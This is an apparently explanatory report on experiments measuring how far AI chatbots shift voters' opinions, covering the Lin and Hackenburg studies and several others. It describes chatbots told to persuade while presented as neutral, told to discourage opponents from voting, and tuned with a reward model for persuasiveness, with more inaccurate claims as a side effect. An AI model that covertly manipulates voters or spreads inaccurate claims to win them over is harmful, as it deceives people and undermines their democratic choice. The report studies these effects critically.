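Even a well-designed experiment will usually miss moderate differences between groups. Suppose researchers randomly assign half of N people to talk with an AI, and votes are evenly split. The standard error of the average effect, a measure of its uncertainty, is about 100/√N percentage points. If they split the sample into two equal groups, each group's estimate is √2 times as uncertain, and subtracting one from the other multiplies the uncertainty by √2 again. The difference between the groups therefore has a standard error of about 200/√N percentage points, twice that of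 the average effect.

A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is about 2.8 times its standard error. By that standard, detecting a 5-point difference in effect between two halves of the sample requires about 12,500 people, four times as many as detecting an average effect of 5 points. If one group makes up only a tenth of the sample, it requires about 35,000.

The imperfect screen described earlier would be even harder to verify. Conversations produced 6.7 votes per 100 among the people it flagged and 4.1 per 100 among the rest. A study would need about 50,000 people to show that this gap was real.

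Asking for people's opinions before the conversation greatly reduces the sample needed to test the screen. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, a model that used people's earlier answers accounted for about 90% of the variation in whether they intended to vote for Harris afterwards. Removing that variation cuts the necessary sample to a tenth, or about 5,000 people. Researchers can recruit that many for a paid survey, but a campaign that reaches fewer than one voter in ten for an interview would struggle to get voters to answer twice.

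Testing many groups creates the opposite problem, finding differences that aren't real. Velez and colleagues examined 17 subgroups. If no group truly differed and the tests were independent, 17 tests at the usual threshold would have a 58% chance of producing at least one false discovery. They adjusted for this, and most of the differences between subgroups were too uncertain to distinguish. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 characteristics in a project with thousands of participants, and only the two above survived a similar adjustment.

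### Reading the conversation itself

If campaigns could tell from a conversation who was about to change their mind, they wouldn't need rules about age or trust. Several research groups have looked for such signals, but Imai and Strauss's warning applies here too. Predicting a person's final opinion is different from predicting a change that the conversation causes. The 90% figure shows how easy it can be to predict the final opinion. Most people end a conversation supporting whomever they supported at the start, so a model can forecast their final choice very well by predicting no change.

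Jaipersaud and colleagues built classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether persuasion succeeds. They trained the classifiers on roughly 100 artificial dialogues for each outcome, all written by the language model GPT-4o. They measured accuracy as the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen successful conversation higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In conversations between two AI systems, the classifier's accuracy was 1 at the second-to-last turn.

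That perfect score came late in conversations with simulated listeners, whose last reply usually made the outcome obvious. In the test on human conversations about charity, the classifier relied on decisions people had already announced. Most of the original conversations were successes, so Jaipersaud and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, write additional failures. The classifier could therefore gain some of its accuracy by recognising machine-written text. The test would also count it as correct when it identified generous people who would have given to charity without any persuasion.

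Moore and colleagues came closer to observing change as it happened. Their PersuasionTrace project covers 255 conversations, each with a different human participant. Most of its analyses use four-turn exchanges on claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". GPT-5 always argued against the participant's starting view. In the two groups described earlier, the 40 people whose views moved shifted about eleven times as far, on average, as the 44 whose views barely moved.

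Moore and colleagues sorted people into these groups using the whole series of ratings, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have told the groups apart after the first message. They found that GPT-5 had used more emotional language with the people whose views changed. Appeals to authority were associated with less change in a smaller set of 32 conversations and in 750 debates from an earlier study. But persuaders adapt to their listeners, so GPT-5 may have turned to expert opinion because someone was already resisting.

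The project's rule-based simulated listener scored 81 out of 100 for resembling a human, compared with 80 for real participants and about 65 for an ordinary language model playing the listener. Another language model gave these scores after reading 50 conversations of each kind. The scores measure how believable the simulated listener is, not how well it predicts what a particular voter will do.

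Following the same people for longer might reveal more consistent signs of who is open to changing their mind. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) published 3,080 conversations with 770 Italian adults, each of whom talked with one of four AI models once a week for four weeks. The topic was climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. Before each session, participants answered questions about their personality, their enjoyment of thinking and their trust in language models. Afterwards, they rated how far the conversation had changed their opinion.

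The researchers suggest using these data to build predictive models. Such a model could be used to predict who will report having changed their mind, but not who will change because of the conversation, since everybody talked with an AI about their assigned topic and had to judge for themselves what their opinion would otherwise have been. The 770 participants are also unusually persistent, because 2,644 people registered and most of the others didn't complete all four sessions. The data therefore leave out people who stop replying after two messages, as many voters would.

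In a randomized experiment, Velez and colleagues tested whether earlier conversations could forecast how often a chatbot would try to persuade each user. Participants used the chatbot normally for about four weeks before the covert persuasion began. The researchers replayed those conversations with the persuasive instruction added and counted how often the chatbot would have had an opening to argue about basic income. These counts predicted exposure to persuasion. The third of users with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest.

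The forecast did not identify people who changed their minds more. A rise of one standard deviation in predicted openings was associated with a change of −0.003 standard deviations in the treatment effect (interval −0.045 to 0.038). The average covert effect was so small that there was little variation to find. The forecast was also about what people talk about, which may be unrelated to how they respond to an argument. A forecast based on how people react to a first counterargument might do better.

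None of these studies tests whether an AI that questions voters and then chooses whom to persuade wins more votes than it would by choosing at random. Working America came closest, but it used human canvassers and its trials took weeks. To test an AI agent, researchers could extend the trial described earlier, which randomly determines who hears the argument after the opening questions. They would record whom the agent selected, randomly choose who hears the argument within both the selected group and the group it passed over, and ask everyone in both groups after the election how they voted.

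## How far does one conversation with an AI move voters?

Lin and colleagues tested single conversations about four votes: the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish national elections, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. In each experiment, people answered the same questions before and after chatting with a language model that argued for one side.

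For the American experiment, the researchers recruited 2,306 people through two online survey platforms in late August and early September 2024. Each person rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump), estimated their chance of voting, and said who they would vote for if the election were that day. About half then picked the policy issue that mattered most to their vote, and the rest picked a personal quality, such as integrity or competence. All explained their choice in writing.

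Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot, which took six to eight minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for Harris or for Trump. They gave it the participant's earlier answers, which a campaign would normally have to ask for, and let it search the internet. Participants' first messages averaged 32 words, and their later ones were slightly shorter.

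### Harris against Trump

The American experiment had no neutral chatbot, so its main result is the gap between two groups. People who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who talked with the pro-Harris one (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 1.4 points. The gap was about 3.8 points for conversations about policy and about 1.9 for conversations about the candidates' personal qualities.

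News reports gave a higher figure. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, says in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* that in policy conversations the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. These figures cover only the more persuasive kind of conversation and leave out people who already supported the chatbot's candidate, many of whom were already at the end of the scale. They are points on that scale, not percentage points as the article says, so a Trump supporter who moves from 90 to 86 still votes for Trump.

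In the peer review file that Nature published, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one of the paper's referees made the same complaint, that moving from 100 to 98 is an empty concession, and asked how many people had switched. Lin and colleagues replied with the answers to a question about how people would vote that day. The share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after the pro-Harris conversation than after the pro-Trump one (1.8 to 4.4). The share choosing Trump was 2.2 points higher after the pro-Trump conversation than after the pro-Harris one (1.0 to 3.4). The Harris figure amounts to about 36 of the 1,174 people who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot. They may not all have switched between the two candidates, because the question also let people choose a third party or say they would not vote.

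### Discouraging opponents from voting

The American chatbots were also instructed to make participants who already supported the chatbot's candidate more likely to vote, and those who supported the opponent less likely to. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* calls the instruction to discourage the opponent's supporters from voting "voter suppression".

Encouraging people to vote had a small effect. Trump supporters raised their stated chance of voting by 2.6 points after talking with the pro-Trump chatbot (1.7 to 3.6), and Harris supporters raised theirs by 2.4 points after talking with the pro-Harris one (1.7 to 3.1). Discouraging people from voting had no visible effect. The stated chance of voting changed by +0.4 points among Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot (−0.4 to 1.2) and by +0.2 points among Trump supporters who talked with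 the pro-Harris one (−0.7 to 1.2).

This is less reassuring than it looks, because a neutral conversation about the election might have made people keener to vote. If it would have added two points, the hostile chatbots left people two points lower than a neutral conversation would have, and comparing people's answers before and after cannot show that.

The instruction may also have been a poor way to test whether a chatbot can discourage people from voting. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who refereed the paper and later wrote a commentary on it, pointed out that the chatbot had to persuade a Harris supporter to back Trump while discouraging the same person from voting. Lin and colleagues said they had expected this combination to be as effective as possible, but conceded that the mixed message may have backfired. They dropped the instruction in Canada and Poland.

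### Canada and Poland

The later experiments had 1,530 participants in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, all of whom discussed a policy issue. Some talked with restricted chatbots, such as ones instructed to avoid facts. The Canadian and Polish figures below cover only the 766 Canadians and 523 Poles who talked with the standard version. The American row covers all the American participants. Each figure is the difference between people who talked with opposing chatbots, with its 95% confidence interval.

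| Election | Candidate preference, in scale points | Intended vote, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4); Trump 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8); Poilievre 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland, first round | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4); Nawrocki 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

A ten-point gap between people who talked with opposing chatbots means that each chatbot moved people about five points towards its candidate. Compared with their own earlier answers, Canadians moved 4.6 points (2.7 to 6.4) towards Mark Carney after talking with a pro-Carney chatbot and 5.2 points (3.4 to 7.0) towards Pierre Poilievre after talking with a pro-Poilievre one. In Poland, the pro-Trzaskowski and pro-Nawrocki chatbots each moved people 5.2 points.

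These averages include people who already agreed with the chatbot. Opponents moved further, by up to 10 points according to The Star's *Studies* (2025), an AFP report. In it, David Rand, a senior author of the paper, says that "roughly one in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland switched" their intended vote. In the review file, Lin and colleagues describe the result more narrowly, as a change of roughly ten percentage points among people who had not initially supported the chatbot's candidate. Among all the Canadians who talked with the pro-Carney chatbot, the share intending to vote for his party rose by 5.0 points (3.2 to 6.8). The pro-Poilievre chatbot raised the share for his party by 7.2 points (4.5 to 9.9). A campaign that talked with everyone should expect a shift closer to these figures than to one in ten.

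The conversations had little effect on whether people planned to vote. Of the four groups of supporters in the two countries, only Trzaskowski's became measurably more likely to vote, by 4.4 points (1.0 to 7.8), after talking with their own candidate's chatbot rather than the rival's.

Lin and colleagues suggest three reasons why the American effects were much smaller. Americans had already heard a lot about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. American voters also have fewer alternatives, because the United States has two main parties while Canada and Poland have several. Finally, the American chatbots had a confusing instruction to persuade opponents while discouraging them from voting.

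The Polish data count somewhat against the explanation based on the number of parties. The researchers also asked Poles how they would vote in a runoff between only Trzaskowski and Nawrocki. The effects were larger than in the first round, at 11.4 percentage points for Trzaskowski (6.5 to 16.2) and 13.3 for Nawrocki (8.1 to 18.4). The comparison with the United States is suggestive at best, because some Poles would have had to choose someone other than their first choice, which most Americans do not have to do.

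Prior exposure is a better-supported explanation. Kalla and Broockman found the same pattern with human canvassers, who persuaded voters in primaries and ballot measures but hardly at all in the last weeks of a general election. However, the American experiment took place two months before the vote, and no one has randomly varied how much people already knew about the candidates. The choice of AI model probably matters less. Canadians talked with a model from the GPT, DeepSeek or Llama families, and Lin and colleagues detected no difference in persuasiveness between them, although the groups were too small to rule out a difference of several points.

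### A ballot measure few people had thought about

The largest effects came from Massachusetts, where 501 people discussed Question 4, a proposal to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. The shifts given earlier were 14.8 points among opponents (6.0 to 23.7) and 5.6 among supporters (2.3 to 8.9). Each measures the effect of a single chatbot, because this experiment had control conversations for people with strong views.

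The 193 people in between talked with a chatbot that argued for one side or the other. The two groups finished 22.7 points apart (17.0 to 28.5), nearly eight times the gap in the Harris and Trump experiment. This gap again combines the effects of two chatbots, which would be about 11 points each if they were equal.

The conversations also shifted views on some other drug questions, though by less. Among people with middling views, the two groups afterwards differed by 8.9 points on legalising drugs in general (interval 4.5 to 13.2), 5.3 on legalising synthetic drugs (1.3 to 9.2) and only 2.6 on cannabis (−0.8 to 6.1). Most adults in Massachusetts have had years to form a view of cannabis, which has been legal there since 2016. Few had thought for long about psychedelics, and people with few existing considerations give a new argument more weight, as Zaller's account of survey answers would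 predict. This makes obscure ballot measures a more promising target for AI persuasion than presidential elections.

### Accuracy on the left and right

The researchers told the chatbots to base their arguments on facts and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards. They had another AI model, from the search company Perplexity, check the messages against the web and score each from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate).

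In the American experiment, the pro-Trump messages scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy on average than the pro-Harris ones. The gap shrank from about 35 points in the first message of a conversation to about 9 in the last, mainly because the pro-Trump chatbot became more accurate. Lin and colleagues also had 12 other models write a first reply to 400 of the participants. Across those models, replies supporting Trump scored 49 points (45 to 52) lower than replies supporting Harris.

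The chatbots for right-wing candidates were also less accurate in the other two elections, but the gaps were much smaller, at about 5 points in Canada and 6 in Poland. On psychedelics, the two sides were equally accurate, with a median score of 90. Much of the American gap may therefore be specific to Trump and Harris, with only a small part due to a general difference between left and right. Vargiu and Nai think the pattern reflects imbalances in what the models "know".

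The scores reflect bias as well as falsehood. One pro-Trump message credited his tax reforms and focus on jobs with strong economic growth, and scored 25 because it left out trends that had begun under Barack Obama. A pro-Harris message praising her transparency scored 0, partly for being "subjective and heavily biased". Both are one-sided judgements of the kind any campaign makes. A referee asked whether such statements can be fact-checked. The researchers answered that claims about character rest on factual claims, and supplied examples, but in those examples the checker marked messages down for bias as well as error.

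Lin and colleagues tested the checker in two ways. On 207 news articles, its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the average rating of three professional fact-checkers, whose own ratings correlated at only 0.62 with one another. This is good evidence that the checker can judge news articles. A panel of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, averaged together, also agreed with its verdict on each of 80 chatbot statements, but this evidence is weaker because the panel members had read the verdict before responding.

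Inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. More accurate conversations were about as persuasive as less accurate ones, and the pro-Trump chatbot was, if anything, slightly less effective than the opposing one.

### What participants knew, and whether they answered to please

Published descriptions of the American experiment disagree about whether participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) says they did. According to the methods published by Lin and colleagues, participants were told that the study's purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. Only after the study did they learn that it had been instructed to persuade them. The methods are the better source because they describe the procedure step by step.

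People who believe they are talking with a neutral assistant may accept its claims more readily than people who know that a candidate's staff set it up. Most participants could presumably tell within a message or two that the chatbot favoured one side, but noticing a slant is different from being told about it in advance. The results therefore apply best to chatbots that hide their purpose, and they may overstate how far a campaign's openly partisan chatbot would move voters.

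A second worry is that people on survey platforms, who usually take part for money, say what they think the researchers want to hear. After several minutes of praise for Carney, participants can easily guess what that is. None of the referees raised this concern, but several of the researchers' results bear on it.

In the American experiment, people's feelings towards the two parties did not change. Ratings of Democrats differed by 0.0 points (−1.0 to 0.9) between people who had the opposing conversations, and ratings of Republicans by 0.3 (−0.6 to 1.2). People trying to please the pro-Harris chatbot might also have rated her party higher.

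The restricted chatbots in Canada and Poland provide a stronger test of whether participants changed their answers to please. A chatbot that avoids facts still plainly favours one candidate, so a participant who wants to please has much the same clue about what to answer. Yet the gap in candidate preference with these chatbots was only about 4 points in Canada and about 2 in Poland, compared with 10 points with the unrestricted versions. If the wish to please was equally strong with both versions, it explains at most those 4 and 2 points. That assumption could be wrong, because people may feel more obliged to agree with someone who has argued well. A third of the American effect also remained more than a month later, when any politeness towards the chatbot should have worn off, though people could have remembered their earlier answers.

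### The referees' other objections

One referee argued that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot on a survey platform may be unusually open to new arguments, and that distraction and cynicism would weaken the effect in a real campaign. Lin and colleagues accepted almost all of this, according to the review file. They added to the paper that people who join survey panels and choose studies about AI may respond more than others, and that getting voters to talk with a campaign's chatbot at all would be a major challenge, especially the opposition supporters who moved furthest.

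Dropout is a related problem. In the American experiment, 2,306 of the 2,457 people who answered the opening questions finished. The dropout rate was 6% there, 10% in Canada and 11% in Poland. People were about equally likely to quit whichever side the chatbot took, so dropout probably didn't create the difference between the groups. But the results describe only people who finished. The software did not save unfinished conversations, so the researchers can't say whether people quit because they were bored or annoyed.

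Vargiu and Nai objected to the preference scale because it sets one candidate against the other, so a rating of 50 could mean liking both equally, disliking both or not caring. They wondered whether forcing the comparison had inflated the effect. Lin and colleagues replied that effects were similar in size on the question about voting, which offered other candidates and the option of staying at home, and the figures in the table support this.

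The longest argument in peer review was over a referee's request to correct for the number of outcomes and subgroups tested. Lin and colleagues at first refused, saying they had preregistered only one or two main outcomes for each experiment, but they added the corrections when the referee insisted. The main results held, and they withdrew only the conclusion that strong opponents of psychedelics had moved further than strong supporters. The referee also said that after correction the effects would look like those of earlier human persuasion. That was a mistake, because such corrections change how confident one can be in an effect but not its estimated size.

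The experiments can't show whether anybody voted differently. To avoid influencing the election, Lin and colleagues told participants before election day that the chatbots had been trying to persuade them.

### Chatbots against campaign adverts

404 Media and Science in Poland both report that the American conversations had about four times the effect of video adverts in the 2016 and 2020 elections. This comparison uses the 3.9-point effect among likely Trump voters who discussed policy with the pro-Harris chatbot. Those voters were a responsive group and policy conversations were the more persuasive kind, whereas the usual figures for adverts are averages over everyone who watched.

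The average American conversation moved voters somewhat more than the average advert, but not nearly four times as much. Halving the overall gap between the chatbots gives an average of about 1.4 points each, compared with about 1.2 points of favourability for the 2016 adverts that Coppock and colleagues tested. On intended votes, half of the chatbot gap is between 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the adverts. In their reply to the referees, Lin and colleagues said that the effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional adverts, particularly in the presidential election.

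Canada and Poland look different, with a chatbot moving voters by about 5 scale points. But the figures for adverts come from American presidential elections, where every kind of persuasion seems to be hardest, so a Canadian advert might also have done better than an American one.

Comparing separate studies like this is rough because their samples, questions and dates differ. It is fairer to randomly assign people to a chatbot or an advert within one experiment and ask everyone the same questions. Chen and colleagues did this in survey experiments in 2025 and found chatbots about as persuasive as an advocate on video or a real campaign advert. This suggests that a campaign would have gained little by replacing its adverts with conversations if people were sure to pay attention to either.

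In March 2026, Chen, Kalla and Le tested newer models against adverts, and this time the models did better. A likely reason is that the models available to campaigns have improved, having changed several times since 2024. Vargiu and Nai report that in a 2025 study of 19 models by Hackenburg and colleagues, each tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model raised its persuasive effect by about 1.6 percentage points. Results from 2024, including the American ones above, may therefore understate what current models can do in the same setting.

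Even in a fair experiment of this kind, every participant has to watch the advert or talk with the chatbot. Outside a survey, people can be shown an advert they never asked to see, but a conversation lasts only as long as the voter keeps replying. A chatbot twice as persuasive as an advert would still win fewer votes if fewer than half as many people talked with it.

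## Why are AI systems persuasive in conversation?

When Lin and colleagues told some of their Canadian and Polish chatbots to avoid facts, those chatbots were less than half as persuasive. People seem to have responded mostly to what the chatbots told them, and less to having a polite listener. But a chatbot's persuasiveness could also depend on the size of the model, how its developer trained it, or whether it holds a conversation.

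In December 2025 *Science* published the largest attempt to separate these causes, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The researchers, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran three survey experiments in which British adults had more than 91,000 conversations with 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political positions, such as cutting net carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more.

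The study had 42,357 different participants, according to account records from Prolific, the survey platform. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) gives "nearly 77,000 UK participants", but the exact figure, 76,977, is the total for three experiments, and many people joined more than one. The comparisons are still fair because the researchers randomly assigned people again in each experiment, but the sample is less varied than the larger number suggests.

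Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, explained their rating, and then exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model. They could stop after two rounds without losing pay, but they averaged seven rounds over nine minutes. The models had instructions to persuade participants without admitting it. A control group talked with an AI about a nonpolitical topic, such as cats or dogs. The paper reports the differences between the groups in percentage points, but they are points on the 0-to-100 scale.

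### A conversation against a single message

Conversations with a model persuaded people more than a 200-word message it had written, which some participants read instead. GPT-4o's message moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. GPT-4.5's message moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them 3.6 points more. The paper reports that conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. The GPT-4o figures above give 48%, perhaps because the 6.1 comes from a smaller group who also answered a later survey.

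In a conversation, the model can answer objections, but it can also say far more than fits in 200 words. The experiment doesn't show which of these made the difference.

Research on conspiracy theories suggests that much of a conversation's persuasive effect may not depend on the back-and-forth. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. An AI then either discussed the theory with them or sent a single message written for that person. The message achieved an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%, so the back-and-forth may or may not have added to the effect. However, even the single message answered reasons the participant had just typed, which a leaflet can't do.

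### Larger models and better training

Developers build a language model in two stages. They first train it on a vast amount of text, and then give it further training, called post-training, that shapes how it behaves in conversation. Researchers often measure a model's scale by the computing power used in the first stage. The models in these experiments covered an enormous range:

| Model | Computing power, relative to the smallest | Effect, in scale points |
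|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion | 23 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | about 5,100 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | about 5,300 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | about 5,300 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 29,000 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | about 64,000 | 9.1 |

Across all the models, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The clearest evidence comes from Qwen and Llama models that Hackenburg and colleagues gave identical post-training, so they differed mainly in size. Their gain per tenfold increase was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25). Among models post-trained by their developers, size made no reliable difference (0.32 points, −1.18 to 1.85).

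The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but OpenAI post-trained them differently, and the newer one moved people 3.5 points further when the researchers compared them directly. The trend for model size predicts a gain of only 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A routine update to a chatbot could therefore make it much more persuasive without making the model larger.

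### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They first had Llama models imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. Some of those conversations probably went well because of the listener, and a model can't reproduce that by imitating the persuader.

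A reward model, which is a second model that scores possible replies, worked better. The researchers trained GPT-4o to score replies by how far each was likely to move the listener, using 56,283 earlier conversations for which they knew each person's final opinion.

Suppose a participant objects that nuclear power stations take too long to build. The chatbot drafts at least 12 replies. It might give construction times in other countries in one, concede the delay but argue that it is worth the wait in another, and ask what the participant would build instead in a third. The reward model takes the conversation so far with each draft added and predicts how persuasive the whole conversation will be. The system sends the draft with the highest score, then repeats the process after the participant's next message. Over seven rounds, it chooses from at least 84 drafts, of which the participant sees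 seven.

Imai and Strauss warned that predicting someone's final opinion is usually a poor way to find out what changed it. That is less of a problem here because all 12 drafts are for the same person at the same moment, so any difference in their scores must come from the drafts. The reward model could still have learned misleading patterns from the old conversations. The researchers checked by randomly assigning some participants to a chatbot with a reward model.

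For the Llama models, the reward model added 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3. It raised the effect of the smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, from 5.9 points to 9.0. That was about level with the older GPT-4o and higher than the 7.6 points for the 405-billion-parameter Llama without a reward model, which took about 50 times as much computing power to train.

Leading commercial models gained much less, 0.63 points (0.21 to 1.05) on an effect of 9.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, giving the reward model less variation to choose from. The drafts in each set also all followed the same persuasion strategy, so a system that could choose between strategies might gain more.

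### Who could build such a system?

The researchers conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. Small open models can run on a laptop, and nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded them.

Their own system doesn't quite prove this. Llama wrote the replies, but a reward model trained from GPT-4o chose between them, and OpenAI could close the account of anyone it caught misusing that model. Training the reward model also took tens of thousands of conversations with people who rated their opinions before and after. A government or well-funded campaign could pay for these, but a lone activist probably couldn't. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't share the transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. An open model might be able to choose the replies instead,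 but the experiments didn't test one.

Most campaigns would have little reason to train a reward model, because the newer GPT-4o, with no special training, moved people 11.8 points, well above the small Llama with its reward model. A reward model is most useful to people whom commercial developers would refuse to serve.

### Eight ways to argue

An easier way to change how a model argues is to give it different instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each chatbot one of eight instructions. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as it could. Six others were to supply facts and evidence, tell stories, point out that similar people agreed, appeal to the listener's moral values, argue like a politician in a debate, or ask about the listener's views at length before making a case (known as deep canvassing). The eighth described all the strategies and let the model choose.

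Instructing the model to give information worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, 2.29 more than the basic instruction (1.84 to 2.75), while the next-best strategy beat the basic instruction by 1.37. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. A paragraph of written advice on supplying evidence therefore increased persuasion about as much as the reward model did for Llama, and anyone who can write a prompt can provide that advice. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point.

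These results don't show that stories and careful listening fail when people use them. An AI has no experiences of its own to recount, and listeners may find its sympathy unconvincing. Deep canvassing also fills part of a nine-minute conversation with questions.

Costello and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more drastic test, in which they told their AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning. It used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead, and reduced belief in the participant's conspiracy theory by 3.8 points out of 100, compared with 10.9 points in an ordinary conversation.

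### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, true or false, to find out what the information instruction had changed. They call this count information density. GPT-4o did the counting, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

The information instruction led the newer GPT-4o to make more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all chatbot versions in the study, and 75% among the models post-trained by their developers.

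The link between the number of claims and persuasion is less clear for the reward model. It increased the number of claims made by the Llama models by only 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The reward model must have chosen replies that were better in some other way, perhaps with more relevant claims.

Newer models may make more claims without any special effort to increase the number. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a newer model with the same persuasion instruction and 60 of the same positions. The model made 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the 2025 experiments. That average includes some very small models, so the comparison exaggerates how much the best models have changed.

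### More claims and more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues had another version of GPT-4o search the web and rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. They counted a rating above 50 as accurate. By this standard 19% of the claims were inaccurate, but the most persuasive models did worse, especially when they had instructions to give information:

| Model | Inaccurate claims, information instruction | Inaccurate claims, other instructions |
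|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 38% | 22% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 44% | 30% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 28% | 18% |

The two rows for GPT-4.5 come from experiments weeks apart, yet they differ by 12 to 16 points. The exact error rates are therefore uncertain, though the information instruction raised them in both experiments. The ratings seem reasonably reliable, since they correlated at 0.84 with the fact-checkers' verdicts.

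Other changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. The reward model lowered Llama's share by 2.2 points. Imitating successful conversations, which hardly affected persuasion, raised it by 4.9 points.

The evidence suggests that the models' falsehoods are a side effect of producing so many claims rather than a cause of their persuasiveness. Among versions that made the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. When the researchers told one Llama model to invent information, it persuaded people 0.7 points less, a difference that could be due to chance. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

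Finally, the researchers estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive AI model, training and instructions. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations likely to have had the largest effects, then measured their actual effects. These conversations moved people 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and moved those who had started out opposed by 26.1 points. They contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, or nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in a typical conversation.

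### AI against experienced human persuaders

If AI persuades by supplying information quickly, it should have an advantage over people who are skilled at arguing but have to type. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by matching participants live with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The AI models were newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all were given the information instruction. The conversations covered ten British policy questions.

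The human persuaders had varying amounts of skill and help:

| Human persuaders | Preparation and rewards | Their effect, in scale points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey participants | £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | Practice in the tournament, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight paid hours of research, choice of issues, the same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
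| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice, £140 an hour, the same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but did worse than the debaters. The most persuasive human, a debater who had received extra coaching, moved people an estimated 9.9 points, 4.0 points less than the AI. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group.

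Human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were about as persuasive as the others. Choosing stories over facts therefore doesn't explain why the humans were less persuasive than the AI. Confident language doesn't explain it either, because the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did.

The test put the human persuaders at some disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop them from using AI-written text, and the persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be faster. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, so they provide little evidence of how persuasive a canvasser at the door or a friend would be.

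### Slowing the AI down

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap from both sides. They invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more claims (1.6 more per conversation), but their effect on listeners rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (−0.5 to 2.5). If claims are what persuade people, so few extra ones were unlikely to produce a large improvement.

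The researchers also limited the AI's replies to the length and speed of the human debaters' replies. In the first experiment, the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. The limited AI averaged 55 words and waited about 92 seconds before replying.

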